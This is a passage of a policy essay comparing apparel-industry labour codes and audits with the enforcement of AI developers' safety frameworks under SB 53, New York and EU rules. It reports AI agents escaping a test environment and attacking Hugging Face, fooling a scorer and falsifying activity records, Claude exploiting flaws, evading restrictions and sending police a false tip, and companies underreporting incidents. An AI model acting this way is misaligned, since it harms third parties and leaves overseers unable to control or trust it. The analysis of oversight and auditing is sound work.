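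Kasky sued Nike under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the state's false advertising law. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate and that the constitution protected its speech. Two lower courts agreed, but the California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002), Justice Kennard held that the statements were commercial speech, which gets less protection, because Nike had made them to its customers, about its own operations, to sell its products. A company could still defend its labour practices vigorously, but its factual claims had to be true.

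The court never decided whether Nike's statements were false. The US Supreme Court took the case and then dismissed it without a ruling, and in 2003 Nike settled for $1.5 million, which went to the Fair Labor Association. The following year California voters restricted private suits under the law to people who had lost money or property, so someone in Kasky's position could no longer sue, though public prosecutors still can.

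*Kasky* lets a court punish a company for misdescribing its conduct, not for breaking its code. A brand that admitted its suppliers violated the code would have faced little risk under this theory. The same limit applies to AI safety policies. "We monitor every test" is a statement of fact that may be false when the company publishes it. "We will pause if a model crosses this threshold" is a promise, and breaking it doesn't prove that it was deceptive when made. California law does treat a promise as fraud if the company never intended to keep it, but that intent is hard to prove.

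### How clothing brands bound themselves in Bangladesh

The Bangladesh Accord, the strongest apparel agreement, avoided these problems by giving unions a contractual right to complain. Brands began signing it with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and with Bangladeshi unions in May 2013, weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse killed 1,134 people. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

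The brands took on duties of their own. They had to fund an independent inspection programme, contributing up to $500,000 a year based on how much they bought. They had to require their suppliers to make repairs, and they had to negotiate commercial terms that made the repairs financially feasible. This last duty addressed price pressure, which ordinary supplier codes did not cover.

A union that thought a brand had failed to do its part could take the dispute to a steering committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives. Either party could then appeal to binding arbitration, a private hearing before agreed judges, and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the result. The unions used this procedure against two brands in 2016, alleging that the brands had not pushed suppliers to meet repair deadlines or helped to make the repairs affordable. The tribunal ruled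 in 2017 that the claims could proceed, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

So apparel brands have also written rules to bind themselves. Unlike in *Doe*, the unions had signed the contract, which specified what the brands owed them. AI safety policies normally have no equivalent of those unions. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's board can object to a decision, but they are part of their companies' own governance.

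Some brands also stayed out of the agreement because it was enforceable. Gap objected to the legal exposure, and Gap and Walmart helped set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in which brands took on weaker legal commitments. Companies given the choice will often prefer a looser promise to a binding one, and lawmakers regulating AI have to deal with the same behaviour.

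### What does SB 53 make enforceable?

California's SB 53 lets the state enforce AI developers' safety promises. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those that also had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These larger companies must, in the statute's words, "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, therefore describes the commitments in a published framework as legally binding.

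The fine can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to violating the framework, failing to publish required documents, failing to report a serious incident, and making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the fine. A customer, a neighbour or a campaign group can complain to the Attorney General's office but can't make it act.

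Very little stops a company from publishing a vague framework. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and the risks of internal deployment. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the statute sets no minimum threshold or required safeguard. On outside assessment, for example, a company could satisfy the law with the "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found in existing policies.

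SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, but the company must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken the framework quietly, but nobody has to approve the justification. In the previous section's inequality, SB 53 adds a modest fine to L, the loss from being caught, and a little embarrassment to R, the loss from rewriting the rule.

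This was partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The aim is to learn enough to write better rules later. The paper notes that, in implementing the law, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, among other things. The other reason was political. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the successor bill, which dropped provisions on safety and liability.

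The Hugging Face break-in soon exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or actual catastrophic harm, though one category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A company with new security costs has a reason to want its rivals to pay them too, but that doesn't make the request bad.

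### Do New York and the European Union go further?

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but Kodama and Chen note that it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act directly regulates makers of general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and has to show compliance another way.

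| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who can seek a fine | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
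| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fine can be much larger. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €600 million, which might be enough to change its launch date.

The European rules also contain requirements that a company can't remove by editing its own policy. A signatory to the code must bring in qualified independent evaluators for a new model unless it is similarly safe to an earlier model, or safer. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. A signatory's security must at least protect against non-government outside attackers and against insiders, which under the code include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Words like "adequate" still leave plenty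 of room for argument. But a company that wants to avoid outside evaluation can rewrite its framework under SB 53, while in Europe it would have to persuade the Commission.

### What happened when a watchdog alleged a breach?

The first public test of SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that a High rating required. Those safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its makers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

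*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project read OpenAI's framework to mean that a High cybersecurity rating was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when a High rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. It was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

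Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also questioned the evidence on autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public tests of how long a model can work alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

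OpenAI's defence may be sound, but it shows that a company can interpret a rule as well as obey, break or rewrite it. Interpreting a rule is easier than revising it because the text stays the same and there may be no material change to justify. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to be clear. SB 53 contains no instruction to read safety frameworks that way, and if a company's own reading prevails whenever its wording is unclear, the company has a reason to leave it unclear.

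The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. That is normal for a prosecutor, but it meant outsiders couldn't tell whether the office was examining the allegation or ignoring it. The unions in Bangladesh, by contrast, could start a case themselves.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI, this time over the Astra releases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group accused the company of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. This allegation should be easier to settle because a promise to publish a document leaves less room for interpretation than a promise to apply safeguards in certain circumstances.

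### Why did California sue OpenAI under an older law?

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, did so without proper oversight, and misled the public about how careful its testing was. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

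Bonta also claims that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and gave his investigators little beyond public material and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

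OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour by agents. Bonta's allegations are unproven, and OpenAI disputes his account.

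The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which Kasky used against Nike, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a community. Neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53, but the state could still use a breach of it to support its unfair competition claim. As Kennard explained in *Kasky*, that law's ban on "unlawful" business practices lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as unfair competition.

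There are at least two likely reasons for relying on the older laws. First, SB 53 fits the break-in poorly, since state officials had already said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold. Second, the older laws offer different remedies. SB 53 offers fines for a breach of the framework, while under the older laws Bonta is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, return money or property it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

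He is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total would depend on how the court counts violations of consumer law. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Counting each deceptive communication can produce a much larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted violations that way. A company that repeats a misleading safety claim to millions of users could therefore face very large penalties.

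*Kasky* should help the state if OpenAI argues that its safety statements were contributions to public debate. Nike's letters to newspapers and universities were less like ordinary advertising than what a company tells its customers about its safeguards. OpenAI might answer that it wrote some of its technical reports for researchers and regulators, not customers.

The nuisance claim differs in a more basic way because it doesn't depend on a promise. If the state can show that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, it shouldn't matter whether OpenAI had a strict safety policy, a vague one or none. The Wal-Mart workers had little chance with a theory like this because their employers, not Wal-Mart, ran the factories, whereas OpenAI ran the tests itself.

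### Is a White House agreement any stronger?

The leaders of six companies signed the White House AI accord on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of control over advanced AI but no penalty for a company that fails to maintain them. It is less enforceable than SB 53.

The White House had tried something similar with clothing. In August 1996, after a scandal over child labour in Honduran factories making clothes sold under the television host Kathie Lee Gifford's name, President Clinton convened the Apparel Industry Partnership. Its members included companies such as Nike and Liz Claiborne, unions, consumer advocates and human rights groups. In April 1997 they published a workplace code and principles for monitoring it. This agreement was voluntary too, and no company faced a government fine for breaking it.

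The members then spent more than a year arguing about what the code should require and who should check compliance. In November 1998 some of them agreed to create the Fair Labor Association, which would arrange outside inspections of a share of its members' factories. Two unions and a coalition of religious investors quit, partly because the plan did not require a living wage. By leaving, they showed the public that people inside the negotiations thought the result too weak, which did the companies some harm.

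The AI accord's signatories are all company leaders, so no union or campaign group can resign from it in protest. The apparel partnership also led to an organisation that could inspect factories and expel member companies. This was a mild sanction, and the record of private monitoring shows its limits, but it went further than a signed promise. The AI accord is only a few months old and could still develop something similar.

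The accord might acquire legal force in the meantime through *Kasky*. If a signatory told customers that it had all four layers of control in place when it did not, California could treat that as a misleading statement about the company's own operations. A company that signed and made no further claims would face much less legal risk.

### Does enforcement reward weaker promises?

Suppose a developer expects a strict promise to earn it $20 million in goodwill, but thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will later want to break the promise. If breaking it costs nothing, the company will make the promise. If breaking it would cost $100 million in penalties and legal trouble, the expected cost is $30 million, so the company will write something vaguer. These figures are invented, but companies do have this incentive, and it gets stronger as penalties rise.

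Companies have begun to separate their legal commitments from their broader ones. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for that law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI did something similar with its Frontier Governance Framework. There are innocent reasons to do this, since a legal document has to follow a statute's definitions and an engineering policy may need to change faster. But if only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, the state can fine a company for breaking that document but may be able to punish a breach of the more ambitious policy only if the company misled people about it.

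Truth-in-advertising law can also lead companies to disclose less. After the *Kasky* ruling, Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public because of the legal risk. A large AI developer can't withhold everything, because SB 53 requires it to publish a framework and reports on its new models, but it can still make those documents less informative.

A vague promise that a company keeps may be better than a strict one that it drops under pressure, because outsiders at least know what to expect. The sweatshop record is too pessimistic a guide to enforcement, though, because AI safety policies can be enforced in a way that the Wal-Mart code could not. A public official can take a developer to court for breaking its own policy, even if no member of the public can.

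It is a better guide to what companies will promise when they can choose. SB 53 by itself mostly enforces honesty and consistency, and a cautious company can satisfy both by making modest commitments. The Bangladesh Accord went further because unions negotiated what the brands would owe. The European code goes further by setting minimum requirements, and California's nuisance claim, if it succeeds, would do so by enforcing a general duty not to endanger the public. In all three cases, someone other than the company has a say in the standard it must meet.

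## Can outsiders see when an AI developer breaks its policy?

California's Attorney General can sue only over a breach that someone has noticed, and some promises are much easier to check than others.

Anthropic promises a public risk report every three to six months, so anyone can check from the publication dates whether it keeps that schedule. Checking other promises requires access to the model. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Anyone who can use the model can run the test.

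Outsiders can also try to trick a released model into giving dangerous help. A dangerous answer reveals a gap in the safeguards, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the developer kept its promise, because a cleverer trick might have worked. Danger ratings are even harder to check. OpenAI bases its ratings on versions of a model that almost never refuse, but the public gets a version that refuses dangerous requests, and outsiders can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have helped.

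The remaining promises concern what happens inside the company, including internal deployment, protection against theft, the depth of testing, and whether anyone monitors the models as they work. When OpenAI announced its training pause in August 2026, for example, the public had to take its word that the training had stopped. Some clauses are so vague that even an insider might struggle to tell whether the company had broken them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes promises by Anthropic and Google DeepMind of outside evaluation "as appropriate".

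| Who can check | Example of a clause | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | Looking up the publication dates |
| Anyone with access to the model | xAI does not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK | Running the test on the released model |
| Insiders only | OpenAI halts development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Knowing what the company is training and what its tests found |

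In the earlier inequality, p can't be higher than the chance that someone notices the breach. That chance is close to one for a missing report and may be close to zero for a skipped internal test. A company partly controls where its promises fall in the table, because publishing more detail lets more people check them.

### How well could outsiders see into a garment factory?

Violations seem much easier for outsiders to discover in apparel factories than at AI developers. Hundreds of workers walk past a locked fire exit every day, and any of them can tell a union organiser or a reporter about it. Much of what the public knows about sweatshops came out that way. Social audits, the industry's official method for finding violations, were far less effective because many factories worked hard to deceive the auditors.

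Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, collected workers' accounts from nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar for *Hidden Harm* (2021). It heard that managers and recruiters had falsified documents and coached workers to lie. At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers described employers hiding adolescent workers on the premises during an audit or ordering them to stay away. In Malaysia, Transparentem found evidence that recruiters or employers had tried to conceal the excessive fees foreign workers had paid to get their jobs. Some workers went along with the deception because they feared that buyers would cancel orders and they would lose their jobs.

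Transparentem's investigators spoke to workers away from the factory, in their own languages and without their employers' knowledge, which probably explains why they heard things auditors hadn't. They did not ask every worker about audits, and some workers said they had not seen the deception their colleagues described. Three manufacturing groups in India, one factory in Myanmar and one in Malaysia denied the findings.

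Larger samples show similar problems. Transparentem cites a 2020 study by the Cornell researcher Sarosh Kuruvilla, who examined more than 40,000 factory audits in 12 countries and found that 45 percent were based on unreliable or falsified information. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40 percent said they had met workers who seemed to have rehearsed their answers. In India and China, some consultants specialise in helping factories pass audits, and a few have taken the auditor to a better factory instead of the one due for inspection.

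Even so, a bad audit system can be informative. Suppose that 40 of 100 factories break a rule and that 45 percent of those, or 18, fool the auditor. (Kuruvilla's figure measures something slightly different, so this is only an illustration.) The 60 compliant factories also pass, so 18 of the 78 factories that pass, or 23 percent, are breaking the rule. Learning that a factory passed therefore lowers the chance that it is breaking the rule from 40 percent to 23 percent. A reader who knows how often audits fail can use that information, so Transparentem's argument that a distorted audit is worse than none holds only for readers who take a pass as proof.

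The public learns nothing from an honest audit if the client keeps it private. In January 1997 the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported confidentially to Nike on a supplier's shoe factory near Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam. Its inspectors recorded toluene, a toxic solvent, at up to 177 times the local legal limit in parts of the plant, and respiratory problems among 77 percent of employees. The public learned of this only in November, after someone leaked the report to a campaign group and the New York Times wrote about it. Nike replied that the report showed its monitoring was working and that it had already begun to fix the problems. Both claims could be true, but customers would not have known about the problems without the leak.

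In apparel, a factory could deceive the auditor, and a brand could withhold an honest report. An AI developer is in both positions because it keeps the records and decides which to publish.

### Breaches that critics found in company documents

Outsiders have nevertheless alleged several breaches using only what the companies published. About a week after xAI set its limit on lying, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a MASK score of 71.9 percent, above the limit of 50 percent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, noticed the discrepancy in xAI's documents and accused the company of trying to violate its policy quietly. The Information first reported the discrepancy.

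xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues on behalf of the Midas Project that this gets the danger backwards. Coding models often carry out long tasks by themselves, so dishonesty in one of them may make a loss of control more likely. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. Perhaps the limit had pushed xAI to build a more honest model, or perhaps xAI had tuned the model to pass the test. The score is compatible with either.

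The case against Google is less clear. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its policy, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

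A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later added that Google's further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along, so the public used a model for seven days without having seen its evaluations.

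She may be right, but the timing doesn't prove it, because a model can also score much higher when its maker lets it reason for longer. The jump in performance looks material either way, so the clause probably applied. But as she quotes it, the clause commits Google to evaluating the model, not to publishing the results. Google complied if it ran suitable tests before the launch, but outsiders can't tell whether it ran them.

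The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also drew on the developer's own safety report. Relying on companies' own disclosures to find breaches favours those that disclose little. Critics could catch xAI because it had committed to a numerical limit and then published a score above it. Stein-Perlman could not have found such a breach at a company that promised "appropriate honesty" and published no scores.

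The same problem limits the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, gathered public documents and sent each company a questionnaire. Five of the nine answered, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI was one of three companies that failed.

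The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose this. The index therefore puts some pressure on companies to disclose more, but its grades are weaker evidence of how companies behave.

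Such a panel can miss what a company has not yet disclosed. The summer edition considered evidence up to 3 June 2026. In August, OpenAI's staff revealed that the company's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the panel had graded the company without knowing about it.

### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, announced that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, with the help of its own AI-based monitoring, but said it did not know which model the agents used. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

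At first, OpenAI also didn't know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's own monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff found evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. The company admitted this publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It later conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

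Sometimes even insiders don't know what is going on at an AI company. A garment factory's owner may lie about a locked door, but he knows it is locked. At OpenAI, nobody knew about the attack for about a week, so no whistleblower could have reported it and no honest executive could have disclosed it.

The discovery also depended on who the victim was. Hugging Face is an AI company with good monitoring and the skill to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. A hospital or a small business might have noticed much later, or not at all. Even Hugging Face had not named a culprit before OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility, though investigators might eventually have traced the agents to OpenAI without the admission.

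The break-in plainly showed that OpenAI had failed to contain its agents, but not which promises the company had broken, if any. Someone had to look inside the company to find out whether it had carried out the testing, monitoring and security measures that its policies required.

### What could METR examine?

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the behavior of AI agents at its offices for six days over three visits. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail what they could and could not do there.

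They spoke at some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set. They had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, and could not search the company's systems themselves. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

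The investigation did change what outsiders knew. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of their activity records in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not METR, but falsified records are a problem for outside investigators, just as a factory's second set of wage books is for auditors.

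OpenAI set the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, whether its own investigation and planned repairs were any good, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. An outsider would need to know these things to judge whether OpenAI had followed its policy.

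The Decoder reported that METR has acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months, including work on how training produced the behaviour. A quick, narrow inquiry was a reasonable place to start. It mostly covered the conduct of OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI cited the independent report in its reply to California's suit. A reader could easily take that to mean that outsiders had examined the company's own conduct.

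The terms were in some ways better than those of a typical social audit. METR took no payment, though it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work and to say whether the cuts mattered. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

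In a footnote, they add that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This frank admission describes a conflict of interest that refusing a fee doesn't remove, because METR still needs the company to let it back in, much as a commercial factory auditor wants to be hired again.

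### Can outsiders rely on companies to report themselves?

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which sorts unintended actions by its model Claude into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

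IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description, and left the form's name and contact fields empty. The police would have had little chance of working out from the message alone that an AI model had sent it. Outsiders could hardly have found this out if Anthropic had not reported it.

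It was also Anthropic's third such disclosure in under three months. In July the company reviewed more than 141,000 records from its cybersecurity testing and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). It published that finding nine days after OpenAI's admission. OpenAI's scandal may have prompted the review, but Anthropic still carried it out and published the embarrassing results.

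The October disclosure was hard to check, however. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier ones. It withheld the names of the organisations involved and other details, partly because the organisations had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, though it briefed the White House and notified each agency. The reasons for secrecy are good, but the public still has to rely on the company's own account of how bad its incidents were.

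Readers also can't tell from a company's list what is missing from it. According to Xinhua's report on California's complaint, OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to the state and disclosed 27 publicly. If both figures count the same kind of event, someone who had read everything OpenAI published would have known of at most a third of the incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial or still under review. But the state learned of the larger number through an investigation backed by subpoenas, which journalists and watchdog groups can't issue.

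Self-reporting also makes a developer that searches hard for incidents and publishes them look more dangerous than one that doesn't search. If readers compare incident counts without asking how each company searched, they punish the more candid developer.

### Would outside auditors do better?

The most modest remedy is a third-party compliance review, in which an independent party checks whether a developer is following its own safety policy. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues at GovAI, an AI governance research group, set out options for who does the review, what evidence they see, and how much the public learns. They expected such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and possibly cause embarrassment. Anthropic now commissions a review of this general kind, and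 Illinois's new law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law.

A reviewer of this sort could have quickly settled the dispute over Deep Think by asking Google which model was running and when it had finished its tests. But a compliance review can't hold a developer to more than its policy requires. Gallagher predicts that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the separate framework it wrote for SB 53, because she thinks Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. Apparel auditors, by contrast, often failed to find out whether a factory obeyed a rule that everyone understood, such as the one about fire exits.

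Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something more ambitious. Their auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions. They would check the company against regulations and industry practice as well as its own promises. Because an audit can be shallow or deep, the proposal grades audits on four assurance levels:

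- Level 1 matches the best current practice in AI. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and a view of the whole company. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An AI auditor working at level 1 is therefore much like a factory inspector who can study wage records closely but can't be sure they are real. Grading audits by level would at least let readers know how much the auditor had taken on trust, which they can't learn from a factory's certificate. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding, since a developer can change a model within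 days of an audit.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, Charnock and colleagues propose placing evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Most outside evaluators test a model through a remote connection, so they learn little about how a developer monitors its own agents or what those agents have permission to do. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the break-in, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting such assessors, and OpenAI's November pilot followed.

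Embedded assessors could have a fuller record to work from than factory inspectors had. An inspector sees a plant for a day or two and has to reconstruct the rest of the year from interviews and paperwork. AI agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, and often of their reasoning too. Weeks after the event, METR's team could still trace who had written which message. Although AI development is harder than a factory to observe from outside, embedded assessors may find it easier to observe, provided that they get the full records and the agents haven't altered them.

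The conflicts of interest in social auditing would still arise. The inspected company can choose a lenient auditor, pay its fee, limit what it examines and keep the result private. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and impose waiting periods on people moving between auditing and industry. They also call for a body to oversee auditors and for urgent work on other ways to pay them. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators ask for any information they want and require the company to explain any refusal. These measures address most of what went wrong in apparel. But as long as participation is voluntary, a developer can decline them, and evaluators who need access will be tempted to accept weaker terms.

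| | Who decides what the inspectors examine | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Typical social audit | The brand or the factory, with the auditing firm | Usually nothing |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI chose the dates; both sides agreed on the questions | A detailed report, which OpenAI could redact |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Auditors choose their methods and can widen the scope | A summary or redacted report; the company's board sees it in full |
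| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | Evaluators can request any relevant information | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |

### The Global Network Initiative's confidential assessments

Technology companies have already tried a version of this for promises to protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Yahoo had drawn fierce criticism for giving the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist. Member companies promise to protect these rights when governments demand data or censorship.

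Every few years, each company hires an assessor from a list accredited by the initiative. The assessor confidentially reviews internal records and specific cases, then reports to the initiative's board, which includes human rights groups, investors, academics and the companies themselves. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to keep its promises and is improving, and the public gets a summary.

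This is a better design than the ordinary social audit because people from outside the companies help reach the verdict. Yet in the round that covered 2018 and 2019, the board assessed eleven companies and found in favour of all of them. They may all have deserved it, but "good-faith efforts" is a forgiving standard, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell whether the companies did well or the test was easy.

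The initiative's worst moment came in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the US government was collecting data from technology companies. The law had barred the companies from discussing much of this collection with their assessors or their partners in the initiative, so the confidential process had been least informative about the most important threat to privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and a member from the start, resigned because it no longer believed the companies could speak frankly about their privacy and security systems.

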